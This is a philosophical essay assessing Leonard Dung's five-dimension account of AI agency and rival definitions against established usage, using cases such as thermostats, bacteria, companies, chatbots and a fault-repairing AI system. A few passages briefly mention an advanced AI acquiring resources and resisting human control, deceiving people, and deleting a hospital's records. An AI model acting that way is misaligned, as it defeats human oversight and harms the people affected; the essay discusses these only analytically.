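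The table below compares the communities on eight cases. "Clear" means a community has a settled answer, even if a few members dissent. Dennett was willing to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat, but most philosophers would expect an account of agency to exclude thermostats. "Disputed" means members disagree, and "silent" means they rarely consider the case. A definition's implications don't count as usage. Russell and Norvig's definition may well cover bacteria, but AI researchers don't normally discuss whether bacteria are agents. The infant in the table is a few months old. The legal column records whether something can be another person's agent.

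| Case | Philosophy of action | AI research | Companies since 2023 | Law | Biology | Ordinary people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult human | clear: yes | clear: yes | silent | clear: yes | clear: yes | clear: yes |
| Infant | disputed | silent | silent | clear: no | clear: yes | disputed |
| Bacterium | disputed | silent | silent | clear: no | disputed | silent |
| Corporation | disputed | silent | silent | clear: yes | silent | disputed |
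| Thermostat | clear: no | disputed | silent | clear: no | silent | clear: no |
| Chess engine | disputed | clear: yes | silent | clear: no | silent | disputed |
| Chatbot that only answers | disputed | disputed | disputed | clear: no | silent | disputed |
| AI system that works for hours with tools | disputed | clear: yes | clear: yes | disputed | silent | disputed |

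## How does Leonard Dung's account of AI agency use the test, and does it pass?

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, which appeared online in 2024 and in the *Philosophical Quarterly* in 2025, Leonard Dung describes five dimensions on which a being's agency can vary. He calls a being's position on all five its agency profile. A profile gives a more detailed answer than yes or no when someone asks whether, for example, a chess engine is an agent. One system may plan better than another but depend more on human help, and then there may be no answer to which has more agency.

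### The five dimensions

| Dimension | Lower level | High level |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeks or maintains certain states in many kinds of situation | Chooses actions by working out what they would lead to and how good that would be |
| Autonomy | Starts its own behaviour | Also relies more on learning than on built-in knowledge, and can develop new goals |
| Efficacy | Controls a physical or virtual environment while a human supervises | Acts successfully on the physical world without human help or monitoring |
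| Planning | Has learned to pursue some outcomes because they lead to others | Makes coherent plans over long periods |
| Intentionality | Has beliefs | Can also reflect on its reasons, and endorse or reject them |

For the lower level of goal-directedness, Dung adopts Dennett's view that a system has a goal if ascribing it helps us predict, understand or control what the system does. A bacterium reliably moves away from harmful chemicals, so it has goals in this sense. At the high level, a system must consider what its actions lead to rather than act from habit. Psychologists test for this by teaching a rat to press a lever for food and then, away from the lever, making the food unpleasant to the rat. When the rat returns, it will press less if it considers what pressing leads to, but will keep pressing if it acts from habit.

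Televisions lack autonomy because they do nothing until somebody turns them on. Cats have a lot of it because they start their own activities and acquire new preferences during their lives. Efficacy depends on how much a human has to be involved. A system that only gives information to a person, who then acts on it, has no efficacy.

Planning counts only if the system has learned that one thing leads to another, so an insect that carried out a long sequence of steps entirely by instinct would score nothing for planning. Intentionality corresponds to what philosophers call acting for reasons. Dung requires beliefs that can combine with different desires and change with new evidence, but they needn't be exactly like human beliefs. He thinks such beliefs, together with the ability to reflect on one's reasons, are enough for intentional agency, and leaves open whether there are other ways to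 have it. None of the five dimensions requires consciousness by definition.

Goal-directedness has a special place. A robot that moved at random could start itself and knock over furniture, but its behaviour would have no purpose. Dung therefore holds that nothing scores above zero on the other dimensions unless it is at least minimally goal-directed. He combines this with a rule about when something is not an agent:

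1. A system is not an agent if and only if it scores zero on all five dimensions.
2. A system that scores zero on goal-directedness scores zero on the other four.

Therefore, a system is not an agent if and only if it is not minimally goal-directed.

This conclusion goes further than saying that agents need goals. It implies that anything with a goal, in Dennett's undemanding sense, is an agent.

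### Six virtues

Dung defends the account by arguing that it has six virtues, which many other accounts lack:

- **Origin-neutrality:** agents can come about by evolution, design or in other ways.
- **Multiple realizability:** agents can be made of different materials, such as brain tissue or silicon.
- **A distinctive role:** agency explains something that intelligence, sentience and other properties don't already explain.
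- **Faithfulness:** the account agrees with established usage.
- **Determinacy:** for most kinds of beings, there is a fact about whether they are agents, and researchers can look for evidence of it.
- **Informativeness:** the account conveys a lot about how the agency of humans, animals and machines differs.

Dung intends these virtues to count whether the aim is to describe agency or to engineer a useful concept of it. If agency has a nature of its own, an account's usefulness is evidence that the account is true, because its truth would explain why it is useful. If we only want a concept that serves our purposes, usefulness is the goal itself. As with other definitions, a bad fit with usage is a more serious objection to a description of agency than to an engineered concept.

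### The argument for faithfulness

Dung's case for the fourth virtue is short. With one unstated premise added, it goes roughly as follows:

1. An account of agency should agree with usage in science, philosophy and everyday talk, unless proportionate theoretical advantages justify a departure.
2. When everyday usage conflicts with scientific and philosophical usage, the latter should usually count for more.
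3. Earlier research has connected each of the five dimensions with agency.
4. If earlier research has connected each dimension of an account with agency, the account agrees with scientific and philosophical usage.

Therefore, the account is faithful to established usage.

Dung supports the first premise by warning that an account that revises too much may fail to capture what is distinctive about agency. People wanted a concept of agency partly to distinguish being an agent from merely behaving. An account that couldn't draw this distinction would not explain what it was supposed to explain.

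For the second, he cites studies in which superficial features, such as a machine's physical appearance, strongly influenced whether people thought it had mental states. He also sets aside research on moral agency, because a being can act without acting for moral reasons.

The third premise is the best supported. Dung cites work that treats goal-directedness as the defining feature of agency, and other work that connects agency with autonomy, efficacy and planning. He takes intentionality from the standard philosophical conception of agency. The weak premise is the fourth, which Dung leaves unstated.

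### Agreeing on ingredients and disagreeing on cases

Several of the works that Dung cites for his dimensions contradict his verdicts about which things are agents.

Dung bases his planning dimension on work by the philosopher Patrick Butlin, who argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) that foundation models, which learn to predict the next word of a text, are not agents. A model's predictions during this training don't affect what text it is given next, so it cannot learn to produce one output for the sake of a later one. But Dung says the same models have the goal of predicting text accurately, which makes them agents by his rule.

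For the general link between agency and goals, Dung cites Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, among others. They define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. Suppose a mouse on an icy floor can go left or right, and slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. If the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, going right gets the cheese with probability

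0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

If the experimenters lower the 0.9 to 0.1 and the mouse learns of this, going right succeeds only 30 per cent of the time, so the mouse switches to the left. If a program had learned to go right and its engineers had then stopped its learning, it would keep going right after the same change. Kenton and colleagues conclude that such a program is generally not an agent, although the process that trained it is. Dung's rule counts the program as an agent if ascribing a goal to it is useful.

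Dung cites Hans-Johann Glock for the same link. Niederl (2021), in *Practical Animal Reasoning*, explains that Glock's conditions for action exclude a leopard frog that snaps at every black spot it sees, even when the spot is not a fly or the frog is not hungry. The frog's response is too rigid to count as action. A bacterium seems unlikely to meet Glock's conditions either.

Dung could reply that an agency profile records these disagreements without taking sides, which is a good defence of the profile. When Butlin denies that a foundation model is an agent, Dung can say that the model scores zero on planning, and they then disagree only about whether to use the word "agent". *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) similarly suggests thinking about agency along several dimensions instead of looking for a canonical definition.

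But the reply doesn't support the rule that anything with a goal is an agent, because that rule isn't neutral between accounts of agency. In *Agency as Internal Control* (2024), for example, only some goal-directed things are agents. Writers who call goal-directedness the key feature of agency may mean that it is necessary, which is a much weaker claim than that it is sufficient.

### Could any list pass?

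If citing a source for each dimension is enough to make a list faithful to established usage, many lists are faithful. *Active Inference* (2026) proposes intentionality, rationality and explainability. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) proposes intention, execution, adaptation and delimitation, and supports them with sources including Anscombe and Davidson.

Even a bad list of features could pass. Lawyers connect agency with acting on someone else's behalf and being under that person's control, while chemists connect it with the power to change other substances. A list of these three features would have excellent sources, even though bleach would score well on the third.

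Dung can fairly answer that the bleach example mixes different senses of "agent", and that he chose features that influential theories treat as central to a single sense. He can also say that faithfulness is a minimum requirement, and that we use the other virtues to choose among the accounts that meet it. Carnap allowed one concept to have several good explicata, so it isn't a problem if several lists pass. But faithfulness then gives us no reason to prefer Dung's list to the others.

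A stricter test would also consider what an account leaves out. Dung holds that his five dimensions together "fully characterize" agency, but they don't directly measure generality, the range of tasks a system can handle, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel include. A program that makes long plans only in chess could therefore score as high on planning as one that makes them in any field. This omission is small, because people who call a chess engine an agent don't seem to mind that it can only play chess.

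### Does it matter that everyday usage counts for less?

Discounting everyday usage makes the test easier to pass. AI researchers and philosophers disagree about many cases, so if only their usage counts, almost any verdict will agree with some of it.

In Dung's defence, a judgement based on irrelevant features is poor evidence, whoever makes it. If a jury convicts a man because of his tattoos, we don't treat the verdict as evidence that he is guilty. Dung also says only that he tends to favour expert usage when there is a conflict.

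This justifies ignoring the effect of a robot's friendly face, but not ignoring everything that ordinary people say about machines. The participants in Carro and Lagnado's experiments read stories, so a machine's appearance could not influence them. Autonomy was the only component of agency that Carro and Lagnado varied, and participants blamed an AI more when it had chosen its own method, so they were responding to something close to one of Dung's dimensions.

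Experts' usage can be unreflective too. Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency*, complains that the standard AI textbook assumes that artificial systems are agents, even though AI researchers are much more careful about whether machines really understand anything. If Dung discounts what people say when a robot looks human, he should also discount what engineers say when "agent" is just a convenient name for a program.

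### Assuming that machines can be agents

Dung assumes from the start that an artificial system could be an agent. He argues that an account ruling this out would be less useful, because it couldn't describe how AI systems differ in their agency.

If the aim is to describe what agency is, the argument is circular because it assumes that machines can differ in agency. If no machine can be an agent, there are no such differences for an account to capture. The argument works better if the aim is to engineer a concept for comparing machines, so this part of Dung's case is less neutral between the two aims than he intends.

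Usage is also divided. Wong describes a literature split between sceptics and believers, and *AI Agents*, a call for papers from *Inquiry* with a May 2026 deadline, still asks whether contemporary AI systems are agents. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue that current systems lack genuine agency, partly because they operate within objectives that people programmed in advance.

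But Dung assumes only that artificial agents are conceivable, and he accepts that research could show that agency needs a biological basis. A sceptic who complains that today's machines have rigid objectives can agree that a different machine might be an agent, so the assumption does little to resolve whether today's machines are agents. Dung disagrees with Formosa and colleagues because he sets a low threshold for agency, under which today's chess engines count as agents.

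### Bacteria and patients

Dung counts all living things as minimal agents, including bacteria. This doesn't clearly conflict with established usage. In *The Ontology of Organismic Agency*, Desmond and Huneman note that biologists use agency to explain what organisms do, but ask whether the agency of bacteria and plants is real or only a useful fiction. Wong reports that the philosopher Tyler Burge counts certain single-celled organisms as agents.

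Plants are a harder case. Butlin finds it unappealing to call the scarlet gilia an agent on the grounds that its flowers change colour at the height of summer. An article in The Philosophers' Magazine excludes plants because it takes agents to need "two-way powers", roughly the ability either to do something or to refrain from it.

Dung supports his verdict on bacteria by citing enactivists, who explain minds through the way living things maintain themselves. According to Wong, enactivists hold that a system's goals are its own because they help keep it alive. But Dung's own reason for the verdict is Dennett's, that ascribing goals to bacteria is useful. Dennett's reason also applies to a chess engine, since ascribing goals to it is useful, but the enactivists' reason doesn't, because the engine doesn't keep itself alive by winning.

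Dung also says that people with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, have diminished agency. He regards them as agents who score high on the other four dimensions but lack efficacy. The French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby, who had this condition, dictated a memoir by blinking to choose each letter as an assistant recited the alphabet. By Dung's criterion, Bauby had no more efficacy than a chatbot whose user copies out its answers.

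Many people would find this wrong, and some researchers reject it. According to *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026), the brain's capacity for agency doesn't shrink when the body cannot carry out what the brain intends.

Everyday usage gives Dung his best support here. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), his source for the efficacy and planning dimensions, describes the colloquial meaning of "agency" as the ability to take actions or affect outcomes. In this sense, a nurse could say that a paralysed patient had lost much of his agency without suggesting that he had any less of a will. But the same paper restricts its list of characteristics to algorithmic systems and says the list isn't meant to define agency in human beings. Dung reaches his verdict on the patient by applying one of these characteristics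 outside its intended range.

### The calculator and the thermostat

Dung denies that a pocket calculator has goals. It doesn't keep seeking out or maintaining any particular state, and he thinks saying it wants to get sums right doesn't help us predict what it does.

Most people would give this verdict, but it fits badly with what Dung says about foundation models. I can predict that a calculator will show 56 when I enter 7 × 8 by assuming that it does arithmetic correctly, without knowing how its circuits work. If this assumption is only about the calculator's function, not its goals, then the same seems true of the assumption that a foundation model predicts text accurately. Dung needs to explain why the model has a goal and the calculator doesn't.

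Dung doesn't discuss thermostats, which are a harder case for his account. A thermostat set to 20 degrees brings the room back to about 20 degrees after a cold night or someone opening a window. It maintains a state of its environment against disturbance, as Dung's definition requires. It also passes his suggested test for goals, which is whether a system's behaviour serves to repeatedly seek out or avoid certain states.

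On the most natural reading of Dung's account, a thermostat is a minimal agent. *Agents and Devices* (2018), which Dung cites, follows Dennett in calling a thermostat the simplest artefact we can treat as having goals. A defender of Dung's account could reply that it counts something as having a goal only if ascribing the goal is useful. We can say that the thermostat tries to keep the room near 20 degrees, or that it turns on the heating whenever the temperature is too low. These descriptions are about equally simple, so the first may add nothing. But Dung requires only that ascribing a goal be useful, which it can be without being indispensable.

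The thermostat also has some autonomy, because it turns on the heating without being told, and high efficacy, because it warms a real room with nobody watching. Dung says that one system has more agency than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. A foundation model without tools has no autonomy or efficacy, and Butlin's argument implies that it cannot plan. If the model also lacks beliefs, then by this rule the thermostat has more agency than the model.

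Some AI usage supports this verdict. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) gives the thermostat as a standard example of the simplest kind of agent in Russell and Norvig's classification. But Dung also wants to respect philosophical usage, which doesn't count thermostats as agents. A thermostat is a good example of something that merely behaves rather than acts, and Dung's reason for valuing faithfulness was that an account should preserve this distinction.

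Dung could exclude thermostats by adopting Kenton and colleagues' condition that an agent would adapt if its actions affected the world differently. If somebody rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, so it wouldn't count as an agent. But this condition might also exclude bacteria. Some bacteria swim towards chemicals that they cannot use as food, and an individual bacterium probably doesn't learn to stop.

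### Scoring a system that works for hours

The table compares Dung's verdicts on the chatbots available when he wrote with scores for a typical AI agent of late 2026, the system described earlier that spends six hours repairing a software fault. The newer system's scores are based on Dung's criteria, but he did not assign them.

| Dimension | Chatbot without tools (Dung's verdict) | System that works for hours with tools |
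|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | minimal | probably high |
| Autonomy | none | minimal; high level disputed |
| Efficacy | none | low, sometimes more |
| Planning | very limited over long periods | well above minimal |
| Intentionality | no explicit score | some evidence, not conclusive |

**Goal-directedness.** When one repair fails, the system tries another, so it pursues the same result by different routes. To test for the high level, we could adapt the rat experiment by having the user mention, halfway through the job, that she is going to delete the faulty feature. A system that considers what its work is for should then stop the repair or ask whether to continue. Doing so reliably would be good behavioural evidence of the high level.

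**Autonomy.** Dung denied that ChatGPT had minimal autonomy because it did nothing until someone prompted it. The newer system may also start with a prompt, but it then works for six hours without another. An engineer can also set it to start whenever a fault report arrives, which makes it about as self-starting as the videogame programs that Dung counted as autonomous, since somebody has to switch those on too. Whether the system has a high level of autonomy is harder to judge. Dung contrasts learning with what a designer builds in. The system learned nearly everything it knows, but mostly in training that its developers designed, so this training seems to be both.

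The system has low **efficacy** by Dung's criteria because, although it changes files and runs programs itself, a person can usually supervise it. Its efficacy would remain fairly low without supervision because its environment is virtual. Ranking virtual environments below physical ones looks dated, since a system that can delete a hospital's records has more influence on the world than a robot that vacuums the corridor.

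The system may write a test before attempting a repair because the test will later show whether the repair worked. If it learned to do this because such steps lead to success, it meets the minimal condition for planning, and keeping to a plan for six hours goes well beyond that.

**Intentionality.** The system learns from a failed test that a function returns the wrong value, uses this information in several ways, and revises it if a later test shows otherwise. This looks a lot like having beliefs. It may also write that deleting the test would only hide the fault, and decide not to delete it, which looks like reflecting on a reason. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a graded test of intentionality. A system at level 1 for purpose can restate its goals but is easily redirected, and one at level 4 directs itself across different contexts. A system that keeps to one assigned repair for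 six hours belongs between these levels.

Dung also requires that the reasons be the system's own, which is harder to show. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) points out that the same behaviour can come from an objective supplied entirely by training and instructions, and it finds no existing experiment on deception showing that the objective belongs to the model. The system's score for intentionality therefore has to remain provisional.

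The two columns use the same criteria, so their differences come from changes in the systems. Dung explicitly limited his verdict on efficacy to unaugmented language models. In one sense the model itself may have changed little, since it still only produces text and another program carries out its commands. Dung's verdicts depend on whether researchers assess the model, the whole system or its environment, a choice that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists as an open question.

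The comparison is also better evidence of faithfulness than Dung's citations, because he could hardly have chosen his dimensions to fit systems that didn't yet exist. Companies readily call the fault-repairing system an agent but disagree about whether chatbots are agents. The fault-repairing system ranks higher than chatbots on most of Dung's dimensions, as the companies' usage would lead one to expect.

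### What do the departures buy?

Dung's first premise allows an account to depart from usage if it gains enough by doing so. He suggests two possible gains besides the other virtues, and says both depend on controversial assumptions.

One question about AI agency is whether it could give a system moral status, meaning that the system would matter morally for its own sake. Many philosophers think moral status requires sentience, the capacity for pleasant and unpleasant experiences, but others think some kind of agency might be enough. The question is pressing because, as a guest on 80,000 Hours observes, machines could have sophisticated agency without having experiences, and people could copy their software in large numbers.

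Dung's dimensions make the second view more precise. A being without goals has no interests based on agency. A being that can plan has long-term interests, which may affect whether killing it is wrong. If it can also reflect on its interests and endorse them, they may begin to matter morally. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues for the wellbeing of existing AI using systems that observe, reflect and plan. These are roughly the abilities that Dung's last two dimensions describe.

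The other gain concerns power-seeking. Some researchers worry that an advanced AI might acquire resources and resist human control because doing so would help it achieve almost any goal. Dung suggests that such a system would need goals and probably long-term plans, and that autonomy and efficacy would make it more dangerous. A system that relies on people to act for it loses its influence when they stop. He adds that a system without efficacy could still do great harm by deceiving people.

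These distinctions are useful, and others have begun to use them. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026), for example, uses Dung's agency profile in discussing medical AI. The distinctions may also partly justify his verdict on locked-in patients, because someone estimating how much damage a system could do needs to know whether it can act without human help. That dimension plays no part in Dung's discussion of moral status, which is good, because nobody should conclude that a paralysed patient matters less.

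Neither gain depends on calling thermostats, plants or bacteria agents. Dung says that minimal goal-directedness isn't enough for moral status, and concerns about systems seizing power don't extend to thermostats. The low threshold helps with determinacy because it gives a definite answer for most things, but a higher threshold could do that too.

Suppose Dung kept all five dimensions and required an agent to have at least minimal planning as well as goals. Thermostats and foundation models would no longer be agents, and neither would plants or bacteria, unless they turned out to learn that one thing leads to another. Mammals, many other animals and the system that repairs software would still qualify. Dung would no longer agree with the enactivists about bacteria, and he would also have to exclude chess engines that had never learned anything. In return, his account would fit what most philosophers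 say about thermostats, and he could keep everything he says about moral status and power-seeking.

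## How do rival accounts of AI agency fare on the same cases?

The thermostat is the hardest case for Dung's account. To see whether its rivals do better, we can test them on five cases: an ordinary thermostat, a bacterium swimming towards sugar, a company, a chatbot that only answers questions, and the AI system that spends six hours repairing a software fault. Few authors discuss all five, so we have to work out some of the verdicts from their definitions.

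### Choosing a level of description

In "On the Morality of Artificial Agents" (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders set three conditions for being an agent:

- **Interactivity:** the system and its environment act on each other.
- **Autonomy:** the system can change its own state without something outside directly causing the change.
- **Adaptability:** the system's interactions can change the rules by which it behaves.

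Whether something meets these conditions depends on what one observes about it, which Floridi and Sanders call the level of abstraction. In 1961 Donald Michie built a machine that played noughts and crosses out of about three hundred matchboxes. Each box stood for a position in the game and held coloured beads, and the operator drew a bead at random to choose the move. After a win he added beads for the moves the machine had made, and after a defeat he took some away. Someone who watched a hundred games would see the machine improve, which would not be visible in a single game. A third observer, who knew the rule for adding and removing beads, could say that the machine didn't really adapt because this rule never changed. On Floridi and Sanders's account, all three observers can be right, because they are observing the machine at different levels of abstraction.

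This fits badly with how people use the word "agent". A neurologist who discovered every rule by which a patient's brain changes would not conclude that the patient had stopped being an agent. Floridi and Sanders could reply that nobody dealing with a patient has reason to choose the neurologist's level. But then in many cases whether something is an agent depends on the choice of level, and less on the three conditions than it seemed to.

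At the levels people normally choose, an ordinary thermostat is not an agent, because it changes state only when the temperature makes it. One that learns when the family gets up and warms the house beforehand might qualify. A bacterium qualifies, since it swims by itself and adjusts its sensitivity to the amount of sugar around it. A company and the fault-repairing system also qualify. The chatbot is harder to classify. It does nothing until someone prompts it, and its trained network stays the same throughout a conversation, although its later answers depend on the earlier ones. Floridi nevertheless counted ChatGPT as an agent in 2023, calling it agency without intelligence. In 2025 he again argued that AI is a new form of agency rather than of intelligence, and that agency can take many forms.

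In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, Van Lier objects to an earlier passage in Floridi and Sanders's paper, where an agent is any system that initiates a change in its environment, produces an effect on it or exerts power over it. Floridi and Sanders themselves say that a man and an earthquake do not differ in this respect. Van Lier argues that this definition is too broad, because "agent" then tells us no more than "cause" does, and we have to add an adjective such as "rational" or "moral" to say anything informative.

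The earthquake is a counterexample to the broad definition but not to the three conditions, because an earthquake doesn't learn. Van Lier's example of a laboratory in which software plans the experiments is a harder case. The laboratory looks autonomous compared with a machine that repeats one experiment all day, but not compared with a chemist. It then looks like automation at a higher level, because its training and equipment largely fix how it does its work, yet it could still meet all three conditions.

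Van Lier prefers to say that an agent is something that things can be "up to", an idea from the philosopher Helen Steward. An animal has to eat, but it settles when to eat and where to look for food. Its behaviour follows stable patterns that depend on its nature, history and surroundings, but it can also depart from them. Nothing is up to a thermostat in this sense. Van Lier leaves open whether anything is up to a language model. A model's output is partly random, which makes it somewhat unpredictable, but the model may be unable to decline to answer, or to settle anything without a prompt. For now, van Lier suggests that the model and its user together form a "collaborative agent", since the user has to write the prompt and judge the result. That described chatbots well in 2023, but it fits the fault-repairing system less well, because nobody judges that system's work for six hours.

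Van Lier accepts the usage test and wants AI researchers to use "agent" more as philosophers of action do, for the practical reason that we regulate tools but interact with agents. But van Lier observes that we hold a twelve-year-old responsible for writing on the wall and don't hold a cat responsible for scratching the couch. Both are agents, so we still need adjectives that distinguish kinds of agent to know how to treat them.

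### Systems that keep themselves going

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, also accept the test. They want a definition that is precise and that captures what people in science and everyday life intuitively mean by the word. From eight earlier definitions they extract a description that they expect nobody to dispute: an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in an environment. They then turn each part of the description into a condition:

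- **Individuality:** the system marks itself off from its environment, so that its identity doesn't depend on an observer.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system is a source of activity and does not merely undergo the effects of outside forces.
- **Normativity:** the system regulates its activity according to norms, which it generates itself.

Barandiaran and colleagues illustrate the asymmetry condition with a gliding bird. The wind supplies most of the energy, so the bird would not be acting if an agent had to power its own movements. But the bird steers with slight movements of its wings, and they want the condition to cover this kind of control.

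A bacterium meets all three conditions. It makes its own parts, including the membrane that separates it from the water. Because it has to keep doing so, sugar is good for it and poisons are bad for it, and it swims accordingly. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply the same conditions to language models:

1. An agent produces or sustains itself, generates its own norms, and is the source of its interactions with its environment.
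2. A language model does not produce or sustain itself, because people build it and keep it running.
3. It does not generate its own norms, because its developers choose the measure of error that its training reduces.
4. It is not the source of its interactions, because it only responds to prompts.

Therefore, a language model is not an agent.

Adding memory, planning and tools weakens only the fourth premise. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a model without them to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to pursue his goals. They accept that these additions make a system more of a source of what happens. But the second and third premises would still be true of the fault-repairing system, however well it repaired software.

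In *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, Longin (2020) applies the three conditions and reaches the opposite verdict. Longin argues that an AI system's hardware and software set it apart from its surroundings, that it uses computing resources to change them, and that it pursues a goal such as making few errors. Longin concludes that AI systems are agents by this definition and that the definition is therefore too loose. This reading leaves out the requirement that the system generate its own norms, because a program that reduces its errors is following a norm that somebody else gave it.

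Longin's mistake is still instructive, because the undisputed description doesn't contain this requirement either. A robot vacuum cleaner fits that description, since it does something by itself according to a goal. Barandiaran and colleagues say at the start of their paper that an insect-like robot already seems to be a minimal agent, so they need a separate argument for the stricter conditions.

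The argument for individuality is a regress. If a robot counts as one thing only because an observer treats it as one, then something must also make the observer one thing. If that is another observer, the same question arises again, so something must be an individual without an observer treating it as one. This is a good argument that some things mark themselves off from their surroundings. It doesn't prove that only such things can be agents, since a robot could owe its identity to its makers and still act.

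The demand for self-generated norms faces the objection that people often pursue goals that others set for them. A postman delivers letters because his employer wants them delivered, and he is plainly an agent. Barandiaran and Almendros can answer this because they don't restrict norms to survival. A person's habits, interests and plans form a network that she maintains by acting, and particular tasks matter to her because of their place in it. The postman has taken on his employer's goal because it has a place in his network. The same idea explains how a hunger striker can be an agent although she acts against the needs of her body. The fault-repairing system has no such network as far as anyone knows, so they can give this reply and still consistently deny that the system is an agent.

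The account applies more easily to companies. Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, argues that some groups can meet the three conditions without being alive, because their members are alive. A company that replaces the staff who leave, earns the money to pay them and changes its plans when sales fall seems a fair candidate. A thermostat is not a candidate, because it neither maintains itself nor sets its own target temperature.

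### Systems that would adapt

On Kenton and colleagues' definition, an agent would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Their example is a firm that sets its price to maximise profit. Suppose that the firm's umbrellas cost it nothing, and that at a price of *p* pounds it sells 100 − 5*p* a day. Its daily profit is

*p*(100 − 5*p*),

which is largest when *p* = 10. The firm then sells 50 umbrellas and makes £500. Now suppose that customers become twice as sensitive to price, so that the firm sells only 100 − 10*p*. At £10 it would sell nothing, and the best price is £5, which brings in £250. If the firm would cut its price on learning of the change, it is an agent. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

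A further experiment can show what the firm wants. Suppose a benefactor guarantees it exactly £500 a day, whatever it sells. If it then stops caring how customers respond to its prices, it wanted sales only for the sake of profit. Kenton and colleagues turn experiments like these into a procedure for finding a system's decisions and goals from data about causes and effects.

The thermostat fails this test on its own, but Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its designers together as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if heaters cooled rooms. A bacterium on its own probably fails too, but natural selection would have produced different bacteria if swimming towards sugar had harmed them. Kenton and colleagues think simple systems often owe their goal-directedness to whatever created them.

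In 2022 they were thinking mainly of programs that could adapt only through retraining. They noted that a human is easier to test because you can simply tell her that her actions now have different consequences. You can now do the same with a language model. If an engineer tells the fault-repairing system that the test command has begun to delete customer records, a competent system will stop using the command without retraining. A chatbot may stop using tables when a blind user explains that her software skips them. Both are therefore agents by this definition, at least with respect to changes they can understand.

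The procedure also wrongly attributes all the decisions of a human and a robot to a single agent if the two share exactly the same goal. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this mistake and hope to correct it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) points out that the result can also depend on how a researcher writes down the model. In the example of a mouse looking for cheese, the procedure finds an agent only if the model has extra variables for how its other variables depend on one another, although the models with and without them describe essentially the same situation. The paper proposes measuring degrees of goal-directedness instead of giving a yes-or-no answer.

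Kenton and colleagues take some account of usage. They check that their definition includes human beings, whom they regard as the typical agents, and they compare it with earlier definitions. But they determine whether thermostats and trained programs are agents by applying the definition.

### What a company believes and wants

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit define an agent as a system that has representations of how things are, has motivations that specify how things are to be, and can act on both to change its environment when the two don't match. This resembles the standard theory of action, but these representations and motivations can belong to anything organised in the right way.

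A company could then be an agent if it had beliefs of its own, and List and Pettit have an argument that it can. Suppose that three directors agree to build a factory if and only if demand will grow and credit will stay cheap. They vote as follows:

| | Demand will grow | Credit will stay cheap | Build the factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | yes | yes | yes |
| Director B | yes | no | no |
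| Director C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

If the company adopted the majority view on every question, it would accept that both conditions for building the factory are met and still refuse to build it. To avoid contradicting itself, it could let the votes on the two conditions decide. It would then build the factory even though most directors think it shouldn't. So a company that reasons consistently can hold a view that most of its members reject.

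A sceptic can reply that the directors' votes and the rule for combining them explain everything the company did. That may be true, but a person's brain cells may also explain everything she does, and we still say she has beliefs. People also talk all the time about what companies want and expect. List and Pettit take such talk seriously, but they defend it by pointing to what it helps to explain rather than to how common it is.

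The thermostat is a problem for List and Pettit. Its metal strip bends with the temperature, its dial sets a target temperature, and its switch turns on the heating when the room is colder than the target. If the strip represents the temperature, they need a stricter notion of representation to avoid the dilemma of too many agents. The stricter notion might require, for instance, that a system be able to combine one representation with others. But this could exclude the bacterium, which otherwise seems to qualify as an agent for the same reasons as the thermostat.

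List and Pettit's definition favours language models. Barandiaran and Almendros concede that a philosopher who explains the mind by representation and inference will find it hard to deny that ChatGPT is an agent. A model cannot carry an umbrella, but it can infer that its user needs one and tell him to take it. It is less clear that a chatbot has motivations in List and Pettit's sense. The fault-repairing system has a better claim to them, because it compares the software's current state with its intended state and keeps working until they match.

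### Accounts that answer to a purpose

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want to help people govern AI systems, and they don't require an agent to have mental states like a human being's. They take four dimensions from seven definitions in computer science, so usage supplies their starting material, and they rate each system from 0 to 5 on every dimension:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
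|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

On this account, something that pursues no goal or cannot influence its environment is not an agent. For everything else, a regulator can use the account to determine what kind of oversight is appropriate. Periodic review may be enough for a system with little autonomy, while a highly autonomous one may need continuous monitoring and a way to override it. The account does not cover companies or bacteria.

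The efficacy score combines how much a system can change its environment with the type of environment it acts in. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish simulated environments, environments where people must carry out what the system proposes, and physical environments. A system with limited effects in a physical environment scores 3. By this rule, a thermostat has as much efficacy as Claude with tools and more than ChatGPT-3.5. That would be odd as a claim about the ordinary meaning of "agent", but a regulator could accept it because the thermostat scores very low on goal complexity and generality.

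The three categories also leave out a kind of accident that a regulator would worry about, which is a more important fault given their purpose. Suppose the fault-repairing system deletes a hospital's records. None of the categories fits, because the environment isn't a simulation that someone can reset, nobody stood between the system and the records, and the system touched no physical object. Comparing the account with usage would not have revealed this gap.

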